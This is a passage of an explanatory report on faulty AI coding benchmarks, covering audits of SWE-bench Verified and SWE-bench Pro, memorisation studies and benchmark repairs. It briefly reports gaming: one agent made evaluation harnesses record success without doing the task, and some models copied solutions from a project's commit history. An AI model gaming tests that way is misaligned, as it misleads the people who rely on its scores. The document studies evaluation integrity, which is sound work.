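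One of the refuted solutions was for a task about list operations in a programming language. The instruction `a[::-1] = a` should reverse a list, so [1, 2, 3] should become [3, 2, 1]. The model's code copied the elements one at a time within the same list. It overwrote the 3 with the 1 before copying the 3, so the result would be [1, 2, 1]. The official tests didn't catch the mistake because they only assigned values from a separate list.

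Yao and colleagues ran TestJack on 4,487 passing solutions by recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models:

| Benchmark | Passing solutions | Refuted | Resolve rate before | Resolve rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% | 45.7% | 25.8% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% | 51.4% | 36.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% | 80.5% | 74.4% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 18.2% | 64.7% | 52.9% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 53.6% | 35.4% | 16.5% |
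| Total | 4,487 | 34.4% | 50.6% | 33.2% |

DeepSWE accounts for 80% of the refuted solutions. Without it, the overall share of solutions refuted falls to 18.6%. Its high rate is surprising because its developers wrote their tests from scratch to avoid the weaknesses of tests taken from old pull requests. The SWE-Marathon figure is based on only two tasks.

The refutations are better evidence than a model's opinion because anyone can rerun the tests. But a language model still decides whether the instructions require the tested behaviour, which can be hard to judge. Yao and colleagues also audited only successes, so their corrections can only lower scores, just as the WebArena-Lite reviewers' can only raise them. Yao's audit also covered only solutions written by models. Programmers make mistakes with unusual inputs too, and without a comparable audit of human work, nobody can tell how far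 below a human standard these solutions fall.

The number of solutions refuted depends heavily on the auditor. A cheaper version of TestJack fully audits only a sample of solutions to each task and runs the resulting tests on the others. On three of the benchmarks, this cut the cost from about $26,000 to $4,037, or from roughly $9 to $1.40 per solution. It caught 72.4% of the solutions that the full audit had refuted, but about half of the solutions it refuted had survived the full audit. On DeepSWE, the official resolve rate of 45.7% falls to 25.8% after the full audit and 16.5% after the cheaper one. Yao and colleagues blame most of the disagreement on vague instructions, which the cheaper version is more likely to count against the model.

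### Repairs, and whether anyone profited

The maintainers of these benchmarks have generally welcomed the criticism. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, which announces a new version of τ-bench, describes broad corrections to the airline, retail and telecom tasks, many of them from Amazon's audit and some from Anthropic. The changes correct wrong expected actions, clear up ambiguities and tighten the grading. systems-analysis.ru's *τ-bench* dates the corrected tasks to March 2026.

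Zhu and colleagues found serious faults in their own benchmark, CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit weaknesses in web applications. For one type of attack, the grader counted signs of an attempt as success, which raised scores by 32.5 points. They fixed this fault and a second one that had added 10 points. They stress that their audit applies only to the versions they examined, so it should not be held against benchmarks that maintainers have since fixed.

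Zhu and colleagues also report that an agent could make some evaluation harnesses record success without doing the task. This shows what score is possible, but not how any published agent earned its score. The same is true of the 38% on τ-bench, which came from an agent with no commercial use.

In that case, the published scores themselves are evidence that real agents were not exploiting the fault. GPT-5 passed 15 of the 50 airline tasks in the Princeton tests, so it failed at least 4 of the 19 that it could have passed by doing nothing. The model o3 passed 10 and failed at least 9 of them. These agents were evidently trying to help the customer and making changes they shouldn't have made. Cuadron and colleagues found a similar pattern in Claude Sonnet 4's airline runs. Each extra or missing change to the database, relative to a successful run, cut the odds of passing by 96%, while each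 extra or missing lookup cut them by 19%. (Some of that contrast is built in, because the grader looks at the database and not at the lookups.)

The 31 points on KernelBench are different because they come from submitted kernels that passed the tests but were wrong. A wrong kernel may still be an honest mistake that the tests missed. The benchmark overstated the kernels' quality either way, but only deliberate exploitation would reflect badly on the people or models that produced them.

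Checking whether an agent earned a particular score requires examining the attempts behind it. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes this from auditing how a benchmark is built, and proposes checking recorded scores against the agent's log, the grading code and repeated runs. In one such examination, the Princeton group found test tasks among the worked examples in a τ-bench scaffold. The affected results were removed from the leaderboard on 8 December 2025, according to Princeton HAL's *TAU-bench Airline*.

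## SWE-bench Verified: checked by people in 2024, dropped by OpenAI in 2026

In 2024 OpenAI had software developers check most of SWE-bench's tasks for fairness, a step the original automated selection had left out. In August it released 500 of the tasks they approved as SWE-bench Verified, with Jimenez and Yang from the original team as co-authors. Scores on it soon became standard in announcements of new models. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting them because many of the remaining tasks had unfair tests and models had seen some of the answers in training.

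### How 1,699 tasks became 500

OpenAI was using SWE-bench to monitor how well its models could work unsupervised, an ability it treats as a possible danger. A benchmark that scores models too low could hide that ability, and OpenAI had found tasks that were nearly impossible to solve. In one, a scikit-learn user reports that a function ignores its `copy` setting and asks whether he is missing something. The test requires the function to issue a deprecation warning in the exact words the developers had agreed on in a discussion that agents can't see.

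To find such tasks, 93 developers with Python experience read 1,699 tasks drawn at random from the full benchmark. They had first passed a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had labelled, but they weren't necessarily experts in the projects concerned. They gave each task two marks from 0 (no problem) to 3 (severe), for these questions:

1. Is the issue text too vague to be a fair test?
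2. Would the fail-to-pass tests reject valid solutions?

They also estimated how long an engineer would need for the repair and noted any other major fault. Three developers marked each task separately and the worst mark counted, so one mark of 2 or 3 was enough to remove a task. The reviewers flagged 38.3% of tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. These and other faults removed 68.3% of the tasks. The first two shares add up to 99.4%, so at least 31.1% of the tasks had both faults.

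About 539 tasks passed the review. OpenAI chose 500 of them, keeping as many as possible of those that would take an engineer more than an hour and picking the rest at random. Even so, only 45 are that long. Of the others, 196 would take less than 15 minutes and 259 fall in between.

The selection roughly doubled scores. Agentless, an open-source scaffold, resolved 16% of the original benchmark with GPT-4o and 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified. To check whether scores had risen only because the reviewers removed hard tasks, OpenAI compared tasks of similar estimated length. Average scores rose within these groups too, most clearly for the shorter repairs, which suggests that the reviewers had removed unfair tasks and not just long ones.

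The reviewers also removed many tasks that agents could do, as OpenAI expected from such a strict rule. If the 500 are typical of the surviving 31.7%, those survivors account for only

0.317 × 33.2 = 10.5

of the 16 points that Agentless scored on the original benchmark. The other 5.5 points must come from rejected tasks, of which the agent solved about 8% (5.5/68.3).

Judging a test in advance is hard because the reviewer has to imagine correct solutions that nobody has written yet. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026), a paper on automating such reviews, reuses OpenAI's labels, keeping only the tasks on which all the reviewers agreed and removing typical errors. This left 1,076 tasks with a usable label for the description but only 833, about half of those OpenAI had labeled, with one for the tests. According to the paper, human review also takes about an hour of work and costs about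 $100 per task.

### The audit of February 2026

By early 2026 the best score was 80.9%, up only six points in six months. To learn whether the models or the tasks were holding scores back, OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every fault they reported. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the results as percentages, which correspond to these numbers of tasks:

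| Result | Share of audited tasks | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests insist on one particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check behaviour that the issue doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other serious fault | 5.1% | 7 |
| No serious fault found | 40.6% | 56 |

The task pylint-dev__pylint-4551 has an over-strict test. Pylint, a program that checks Python code, comes with a tool, pyreverse, that draws diagrams of a program's classes. Python programmers can declare what type of value a function expects, as in `a: str = None`. A user complained that pyreverse ignored these declarations and wanted to see `a : String` in the diagram. The developers' solution included a new helper function, `get_annotation`, which the test file imports by name. Without a function of that name, Python stops with an error before it runs any test in the file, so a model can produce exactly the diagram the user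 wanted and still fail. Neither SWE-bench's original filter, which was meant to catch such tests, nor the 2024 reviewers caught this one.

The task sympy__sympy-18199 has a test of unstated behaviour. SymPy's function `nthroot_mod` looks for numbers x that satisfy

x^n ≡ a (mod p)

which means that x^n and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. In the issue's example, n is 5, a is 17² and p is 17. Since 17² is a multiple of 17, the remainder is 0 and x = 0 is a solution, but the function doesn't return it. The human pull request fixed this fault and two others, and also extended the function to moduli that aren't prime. The tests cover all three issues, while the agent receives the text of only one. Models often made the repair they were asked for and then failed the tests for the other two.

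The audit found serious faults in 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. Its figure of 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that o3 did not pass reliably, and unfair tests are one reason a good model fails. The tests for the other 362 tasks can't be impossible to pass, since o3 passed them reliably. They could still be too lenient, but OpenAI could not discover that by auditing failures.

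### Wrong patches that pass

Several other groups looked instead at patches that had passed the tests. In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) compared patches written by SWE-agent, using GPT-4, with the human ones. On SWE-bench Verified, 112 of the agent's patches passed, a score of 22.4%. Of these, 14 were wrong and 11 incomplete. For another 37, someone had posted the solution in the issue or its comments. Without these 62 patches, the score falls to 10.0%.

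The leaked solutions account for most of that drop, but they are the weakest part of the case. Aleithan and colleagues count solutions found in either the issue text or the later comments. By OpenAI's description, agents receive the issue text but not the comments, so a solution in the comments helps only if a scaffold passes it on. A human developer would also use a fix suggested in the issue itself. Removing only the wrong and incomplete patches leaves 87 successes, or 17.4%.

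Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, had GPT-4o write additional tests, at about $1.60 per task. They ran these on the gold patch and on patches by many agents, and two of the researchers examined every case in which the results differed. In one example, from the wider SWE-bench, a function in the statistical charting library seaborn had to fit a curve to data with missing values. An IBM agent's patch passed the original test, in which both x and y values were missing, but stopped with an error on the new test, in which only x values were missing. The researchers concluded that 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified had inadequate tests. Of the 584 patches that had passed those tests, 92 were wrong.

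They also found a bug in the code that reads test results. Some of Django's tests print their name on one line and their result on the next, after a comment. The harness then recorded the comment, for example "Regression for #9362", as the test's name. Fixing this bug revealed more wrong patches and brought the total to 169. The corrections changed 11 of 45 places in the ranking and left Amazon's agent, previously first, tied with the runner-up, devlo.

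Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, used a more aggressive method. A language model first writes tests for code that the gold patch affects but the original tests never run. It then writes deliberately faulty versions of the gold patch. For each faulty version that passes, it adds a test to catch it. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 previously passing patches by the 30 leading agents, or about one in five.

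Tests this demanding may be unfair. In one Django task, the agent has to change how Django passes a database password to another program, and the new way accepts only text. The gold patch converts the password to text first, but 25 of the agents' patches do not, so they fail when the new test uses a number as the password. They would crash on such a password in practice too. But the request, as the paper summarises it, does not mention numeric passwords, so OpenAI's auditors might well have classed this as a test of unstated behaviour. The paper's method does include a step that loosens tests tied too closely to the gold patch.

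The results differ widely, even for the same agent. The last row below comes from TestJack, the tool with which Yao and colleagues audited successes in October 2026:

| Check | Agent | Official score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SWE-Bench+*, bad patches only | SWE-agent with GPT-4 | 22.4% | 17.4% |
| *SWE-Bench+*, leaked solutions too | SWE-agent with GPT-4 | 22.4% | 10.0% |
| *UTBoost* | TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 77.8% |
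| *SWE-ABS* | TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 62.2% |
| TestJack | Recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models | 80.5% | 74.4% |

TRAE, the leading agent in March 2026, loses one point under one set of added tests and 16.6 under the other. Its true score is probably somewhere in between, but nobody has established where. The stricter tests also move it from first place to fifth, a less dramatic fall than it seems because the new leader had been only 1.4 points behind, a gap well within chance on 500 tasks.

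### Did the models remember the answers?

When OpenAI released the set, it warned that models trained on internet text had probably seen the tasks. The 2023 comparison of old and new tasks had been too small to show whether they had, but in 2026 OpenAI had stronger evidence.

It used GPT-5 to question three other models about every task: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had the gold patch and up to 15 turns to coax details out of each model. Another model checked that it had not given too much away, and people reviewed the strongest cases. All three models could recall specifics of at least some tasks. OpenAI printed one example for each:

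- GPT-5.2 received the task's ID and part of its title, which says that Django shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. It wrote the two lines that the gold patch adds, including a check for a missing password that the hint didn't mention.
- Gemini 3 Flash received only an ID. It wrote out the gold patch's new rule for valid usernames, with the right line numbers.
- Claude Opus 4.5 received the ID and topic of an issue in Astropy, an astronomy library. It named the file and the function, and quoted the code in question together with its comment.

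Two of these examples are weaker evidence than they appear. OpenAI describes GPT-5.2's answer as the exact gold patch, but the two lines are in the wrong place. The real patch first checks whether the username was passed under another name, such as "email". GPT-5.2's version exits before that check, so it would reject a valid login whenever a program used the other name. The Astropy patch consists entirely of deletions, so everything Opus quoted was already in Astropy's public code before the fix, and Opus may have remembered that code without remembering the fix.

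Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Verification*, retested the three examples with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, which attempted each task in five separate sessions. On each of the two Django tasks, it gave the same answer all five times, within about six seconds and without any analysis. Those patches applied and passed the tests, although the model hadn't seen the repository. On the Astropy task, it analysed the problem and wrote varied solutions. Song tested only nine tasks in total, so the results are weak evidence of how common either behaviour is.

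OpenAI's other evidence is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI staff had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests require a new Django setting named `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly request. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django may have gained an `edit_only` parameter "around 4.1 or 4.2" and that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. This is more worrying than a recited patch because the model's memory of Django helped it pass.

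If all 31 successes came from memory, memory added 6.2 percentage points to the model's score (31/500). The real figure could be lower, since a model can sometimes guess the name that a test expects, or higher, since memory may also have helped with tasks that weren't nearly impossible. Knowing about `edit_only` is also not quite the same as having memorized the benchmark's solution, since Django's release notes describe the change and an experienced Django developer might have known about it too.

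Reciting a patch proves that a model has seen the text, or something very close to it, but not that it needed to see it to solve the task. A model that resolves most of the benchmark could probably have written a two-line check for a missing username anyway. Having seen the patches inflates a model's score only on tasks it would otherwise have failed. Counting those tasks would require training a second copy of the model on the same data minus the benchmark.

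OpenAI also didn't count the tasks that each model could recall. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to such a count. Human experts revealed each issue to a model piece by piece, without the code, and checked whether the model produced details it hadn't been given. Every model tested recalled specific patch or test content for more than 18% of the tasks. The share rises above 65% when it includes cases where the model only named the right file or function, or described the idea behind the fix. A model that knows Django well could sometimes do that without having seen the issue.

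### Naming the file without seeing the code

Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, tried to separate memory of the tasks from knowledge of the projects. They gave ten models the name of a project and the text of an issue, and asked which file needed fixing. The best model, o3, was right for 76% of SWE-bench Verified. Some issues name a file or quote an import statement, which makes the question easy. Without those, o3's results were:

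| Source of the issues | Right file |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 70% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 63% |
| Newer issues from the same projects | 50% |
| Seven other popular projects | 47% |

Higher scores on SWE-bench Verified than on other SWE-bench tasks may simply reflect clearer descriptions, since reviewers had removed the vague ones. That can't explain why o3 scored 13 points higher on the other old tasks than on newer issues from the same projects. This gap is more than two standard errors and suggests some memorization of the tasks, unless the newer issues happen to be harder to locate in the code.

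In a second test, Liang and colleagues deleted the functions that the gold patch changes and asked models to write them again. They counted what share of the five-token sequences in the answer also appeared in the human version. For Claude 4 Opus, the overlap was 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects. In a third test, models saw only the code just above a change and had to continue it. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one changed passage word for word in 31.6% of tasks, and o3-mini in 11.7%. Liang and colleagues didn't run this test on newer issues, so it is unclear how many of the matches were short, obvious lines that any good model would write.

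Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, repeated the file test with two Claude models and other sets of Python issues. BeetleBox is a collection of bug reports, and SWE-rebench regularly adds new tasks. These are the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| Issues | All edited files, from the issue alone | At least one, from the issue alone | At least one, with a list of the project's files |
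|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (500) | 65% | 73% | 84% |
| BeetleBox (500) | 12% | 43% | 69% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 (109) | 17% | 35% | 87% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 (50) | 12% | 34% | 74% |

Prathifkumar and colleagues emphasise the first column, where the result for SWE-bench Verified is four to five times as high as for the other sets. That comparison isn't quite fair, because repairs in the other sets seem to involve more files. On BeetleBox, the model found at least one of the files three and a half times as often as it found all of them. In the second column, SWE-bench Verified still has a large lead, at about twice the other results. In the third, the January tasks are slightly ahead of SWE-bench Verified.

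The file tests are good evidence that models know these projects and some of the tasks, but weak evidence that this knowledge changes how many tasks an agent resolves, because any real agent can list a project's files with a single command.

### The same tasks in disguise

Chen, Yang and colleagues measured the effect on scores more directly. They kept the tasks of SWE-bench Verified and disguised them in four ways:

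1. They reworded the issue.
2. They renamed files, classes and functions throughout the project. In their example, Django's `QuerySet` becomes `LedgerSuite`.
3. They changed the order of the definitions within the affected files.
4. They rewrote the code near the bug so that it looked different but behaved the same, bug included.

Software translated the agent's commands back into the original names, so the usual tests could judge the result. All the models used the same simple scaffold:

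| Model | Original | Disguised | Average actions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 20 → 33 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11 → 20 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 46 → 100 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite* | 56.7% | 42.3% | 51 → 92 |

The starred model attempted only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage, so its 14.4-point drop isn't comparable with the others.

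Of the individual changes, the new names lowered scores by far the most. Rewording the issue didn't change the two GPT models' scores and lowered DeepSeek's by two points, so the models evidently didn't depend on the familiar wording. Agents spent most of the additional actions finding the right code. On one Django task, an agent took 37 actions with the original names and 217 with the new ones, and submitted the same patch both times.

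Odd names could make a project harder for anyone, whether or not they had seen it before. As a control, Chen, Yang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini 110 tasks that were newer than the model. It resolved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. The equal scores are not conclusive, because a drop in the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified would have been only four or five tasks, and chance could easily hide a loss that small. The number of actions the model took is better evidence, since the disguise raised it by 8% on the new tasks and by 76% on the old ones. The disguise therefore seems to remove an advantage that the model has mainly on familiar projects.

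Whether that advantage counts as inflation depends on what code the reader works on. Someone who works on Django benefits from a model that already knows the project, so the original score is more relevant to them. A company with private code should expect results closer to the disguised score. Epoch AI raised the same concern in its review of the benchmark, which it describes as mainly a test of simple bug fixes in a few well-known projects.

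### Scores since OpenAI stopped reporting

OpenAI asked other developers to drop SWE-bench Verified too, and recommended SWE-bench Pro until something better was available. Many continued to use it, and scores kept rising. Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's June 2026 system card, lists Claude Fable 5 at 95% and Claude Opus 4.8 at 88.6%. CodingFleet disputes the first figure. It gives 93.9%, taken from the system card of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, and states that Anthropic published no separate score for Fable 5. Vals AI reported a higher score, 97%, in September.

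These scores are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description of the 82 faulty tasks as extremely difficult or impossible. If nobody could pass them, no agent could score more than 83.6%. An agent that scores 97% fails only 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82. Some of those tasks were probably never impossible, since o3 had only failed to solve them consistently. For the others, the agent must have guessed or remembered what the hidden tests required. OpenAI suspects that models remember it, and argues that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect how much of it a model saw in training. In either case, the last 15 points or so depend partly on meeting requirements that no user stated.

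Anthropic kept using the benchmark but tried to correct for memorisation. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), a paper on a newer coding benchmark, the release notes for Claude Opus 4.7 say that Anthropic searched for tasks the model seemed to have memorised and excluded them from its headline score. This removes the most obvious cases, but each model may be scored on a different set of tasks, which would make scores harder to compare.

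Epoch AI also still runs the benchmark, using a scaffold it substantially upgraded in the same month as OpenAI's announcement. Academic researchers use it to test much smaller models, which score far below the maximum. In October 2026, *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* used it to compare ways of choosing training data for a nine-billion-parameter model, the best version of which resolved 66.2% of the tasks.

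## SWE-bench Pro and other attempts at a replacement

OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The data company Scale AI had released SWE-bench Pro the previous September, with longer tasks and new safeguards against contamination. In July OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro as well, estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. Meanwhile, other groups had tried continually supplying new tasks, using human graders, and rating agents on a scale based on how long people need for the same work.

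### Longer tasks in three sets

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, kept the basic design of SWE-bench but left out very small edits, objecting that 161 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified need a change of only one or two lines. Their average gold patch changes 107.4 lines across 4.1 files. The tasks include new features as well as bug fixes, in Python, JavaScript, TypeScript and Go. No repository supplies more than 100 tasks, so no project can dominate the score as Django does in SWE-bench.

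The 1,865 tasks come in three sets:

| Set | Tasks | Repositories | Source of the code | Are the tasks public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 | Open-source projects | Yes |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 | Other open-source projects | No |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 | Start-ups that sold Scale AI access | No, only scores |

All the open-source projects have copyleft licences, such as the GPL. These let anyone use and change the code, but whoever distributes a program based on it must release that program's source code on the same terms. Deng and colleagues reasoned that AI companies would avoid training commercial models on such code. But the code is on the web, so this protection depends on what the companies do, which outsiders can't see. The start-ups' code is much less likely to have been used for training because it was never public.

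Deng and colleagues also tried to prevent the unfair tests that had spoiled SWE-bench Verified. People rewrote each task description and added a list of requirements, including the names of any functions the tests rely on. In one task, the agent has to make Open Library, a site with a page for every book, look up missing book data in Google Books. Under the requirements, its code must include a function named `stage_from_google_books`, and must log a warning and skip the book if Google returns more than one match.

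Without the requirements and function names, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to tests that reject valid solutions. But the requirements also specify part of the design, such as what to do when Google returns two matches, so they make the task itself easier. A good score on SWE-bench Pro is therefore mainly evidence that an agent can carry out a detailed specification, which is a different skill from working out what the writer of a vague bug report wants.

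### Why the first scores were low

Scale AI advertised that top models scored about 23% on the public set of SWE-bench Pro, compared with over 70% on SWE-bench Verified, and called the lower figure a more accurate measure of ability. Some of the gap of nearly 50 points reflects harder tasks rather than contamination. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) concede this in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, although they use the gap as evidence that benchmark scores exaggerate what models can do.

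SWE-bench Pro's tasks are harder than those in SWE-bench Verified. The human fix changed about 17 lines on average in a sample of Verified tasks that METR studied, and about six times as many in SWE-bench Pro. Deng and colleagues found that resolve rates fell sharply as tasks required edits to more files.

The way they ran the test lowered scores too. Their paper contains two sets of results for the public tasks, and the only difference it states between them is that one set of runs stopped each attempt after $2:

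| Model | Public set, main results | Public set, $2 limit | Commercial set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.6% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42.7% | 17.6% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5, high effort | 41.8% | 25.9% | 15.7% |
| GPT-5, medium effort | – | 23.3% | 14.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | – | 22.7% | 17.8% |

Claude Sonnet 4 more than doubled its score when the $2 limit was removed. The paper's abstract gives the headline result without the limit, "below 45%", and its conclusion gives the result with it, 23%. Under the limit, GPT-5 at high effort failed 541 tasks, and in 394 of these it never submitted a patch. A language model that read the logs classified nearly all of those 394 as tool problems, so they are little evidence of whether GPT-5 could have written the code.

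The 23% also came from the public set, whose code any AI company could have downloaded. The commercial set is better for detecting an effect of contamination because its code is private. Assuming the commercial runs also had the $2 limit, GPT-5 at high effort scored 10.2 points lower on private code than on public code, a gap of almost four standard errors. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 4.9 points lower, which could be chance. These gaps may exist because the private code was unfamiliar or because the tasks were harder, since a start-up's billing system is a different kind of program from a popular open-source project.

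Deng and colleagues built the held-out set for a fairer comparison. Its tasks resemble the public ones but come from other repositories, so an agent that scores much higher on the public set has probably been fitted to it. Their paper reports no scores on the held-out set, which they were saving for later.

### From 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen about six points in the six months before OpenAI dropped it.

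The starting figure matches GPT-5's score at medium effort under the $2 limit. If OpenAI took it from there, part of the rise came from spending more per task. The gain from Claude Sonnet 4.5's 43.6% in the main results is 37 points instead of 57, which is still very fast.

Some of the gain may also have come from memorization. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) collects the footnotes that companies attach to their scores. In April 2026 OpenAI put an asterisk next to GPT-5.5's result on the public set and wrote that "labs have noted evidence of memorization". Anthropic's screening for Claude Opus 4.7 flagged some SWE-bench Pro problems as well. The copyleft licences evidently did not keep all of the code out of training.

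### OpenAI's audit of July 2026

OpenAI published its audit on 8 July. An automated filter first read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts at each task, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. Two separate reviews of those 286 followed:

1. Agents based on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, examined each task several times. They could read the repository and run the tests, which helped them tell a real gap in the instructions from one that a look at nearby code would fill. A researcher then made the final decision. This review judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the public set.
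2. Five experienced engineers reviewed each task. They formed a view from the description, the tests and the gold patch before they looked at the automated analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%.

OpenAI settled on an estimate that about 30% of the tasks are broken and sorted the faults into four kinds. Some tests are too strict, requiring details that the instructions never mention. Some instructions leave out whole requirements. Others are misleading. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes an Open Library task in which the instructions specify one space but the hidden test requires two. These three faults make a good agent fail. The fourth is tests that cover too little of the requested feature, which lets incomplete work pass. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agent-assisted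 review put the figure at only 4.1%.

The estimate of 30% has consequences for the top score. An agent that scores 80.3% passes 587 tasks and fails 144. If 30% of the tasks are broken, that makes about 219. Even if every one of the agent's failures was on a broken task, it must have passed at least

219 − 144 = 75

broken ones. The minimum is 56 with the agent-assisted count of 200 and 105 with the engineers' count of 249. The real number is probably higher, because the agent will have failed some of the sound tasks too. If it passed 90% of those, it passed about 126 of the broken ones.

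An agent can pass a task with an incomplete solution if the tests cover too little. Excluding such tasks removes about 30 from the first review's count and 69 from the engineers', leaving 170 or 180 whose faults make success harder. The agent failed 144 tasks in all, so it passed at least 26 or 36 of these. It may have guessed what the tests required, inferred it from the style of the surrounding code, or remembered the original solution.

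A model may also have looked up the solution. In mid-June, three weeks before OpenAI's audit, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis removed SWE-bench Pro from its index of coding agents. The Decoder reported that the firm did so because some models had copied the correct solution from the project's commit history, the record of all changes to the code. To prevent this, Cognition had deleted the later history before it tested Devin in 2024.

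When Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE, Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points in the index. Codex had scored 31 on SWE-bench Pro and between 64 and 84 on the other tests. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to dislike the benchmark, but Artificial Analysis, which was the first to drop it, ranks agents and did not develop any of these models. DeepSWE also has problems, since TestJack, the auditing tool described earlier, refuted an even larger share of passing solutions there than on SWE-bench Pro.

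The audit is hard to check. Nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged, so the true share of broken tasks may be higher. But the engineers saw only flagged tasks, which could have made them stricter. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI published its findings without the verdict on each task, so developers who want to score an agent on only the sound tasks don't know which ones to use.

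Scale AI does not seem to have published a reply. Deng and colleagues had admitted in their paper that a correct solution can fail the tests, and suggested that future benchmarks also grade code quality, possibly with human reviewers. OpenAI now recommends no existing benchmark as a replacement, and similarly wants experienced developers to write new tasks specifically for testing models.

### New tasks every month

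Jimenez and colleagues had suggested testing models on tasks newer than their training data, but installing the software for each unfamiliar project took a lot of manual work. Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-rebench*, a project of the cloud company Nebius, handed that work to a language model. Their process has four stages:

1. Software collects pull requests that resolve an issue and change some tests. The first round started with about 450,000 pull requests, of which roughly 153,400 were suitable.
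2. A language model reads each project's documentation and set-up files and writes installation instructions. If the installation fails, the model reads the error messages and tries again. This produced a working installation for at least one task in 31% of the repositories.
3. The software runs the tests before and after the human fix and filters the tasks much as SWE-bench does.
4. Another model estimates whether the description is clear, whether the tests are fair and how difficult the task is.

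Badertdinov and colleagues collected 21,336 tasks from 3,468 repositories, mostly for training agents. For the benchmark, they selected 294 tasks from 169 repositories. They run every model themselves in the same simple scaffold, so a developer can't improve a score by reporting the best of several runs.

The last stage is the weakest. Badertdinov and colleagues trained the second model on the labels that developers had produced for SWE-bench Verified, then tested it on 413 labels for each question that it had not seen:

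| Question | Model's accuracy | Accuracy of always giving the commoner answer |
|---|---|---|
| Are the tests fair? | 67% | 56% |
| Is the description clear? | 79% | 80% |
| Would the repair take over an hour? | 81% | 76% |

The model was no more accurate at judging whether tasks were clear than a rule that ignores the task. Automation has therefore brought back the problem of unclear tasks, which OpenAI paid 93 developers to fix in 2024. New tasks still come from pull requests, whose tests someone wrote to check one particular solution, so using newer tasks does not fix tests that are too strict.

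*SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) describes a similar project, SWE-bench-Live, in which an agent named RepoLaunch builds the software environments. According to a table in the survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), SWE-bench-Live has 1,319 tasks from 93 repositories, compared with 12 repositories for SWE-bench.

Constantly renewing the tasks also makes it harder to follow progress over time. If the best score rises from 50% in March to 55% in June, the agents may have improved or June's tasks may have been easier. Running the March agents on the June tasks would show which, but every agent would need a second test. Small monthly sets also add noise. Prathifkumar and colleagues used only 50 SWE-rebench tasks from September 2025 in their memory test.

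### People as graders

Another approach is to have people grade the work instead of unit tests. Blockchain News reports that when OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified, it was investing in privately written benchmarks such as GDPval. Specialists write original tasks for GDPval, and trained reviewers grade each piece of work as a whole. Original tasks have no published solution for a model to memorise, and a reviewer can accept a good solution that the task's writer didn't anticipate.

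Reviewing agents' work by hand takes a lot of labour. If a reviewer needs half an hour per task, reviewing one agent's work on 500 tasks takes 250 hours, and reviewing the next agent's takes another 250. Reviewers also disagree, and a study of SWE-bench Verified indicates how much that matters.

In March 2026 METR (2026) reported a study in which four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed patches for their own projects. The patches covered 95 tasks and came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers reviewed 265 patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests and 31 that had failed. They judged whether they would merge each one, without being told whether a person or a model had written it.

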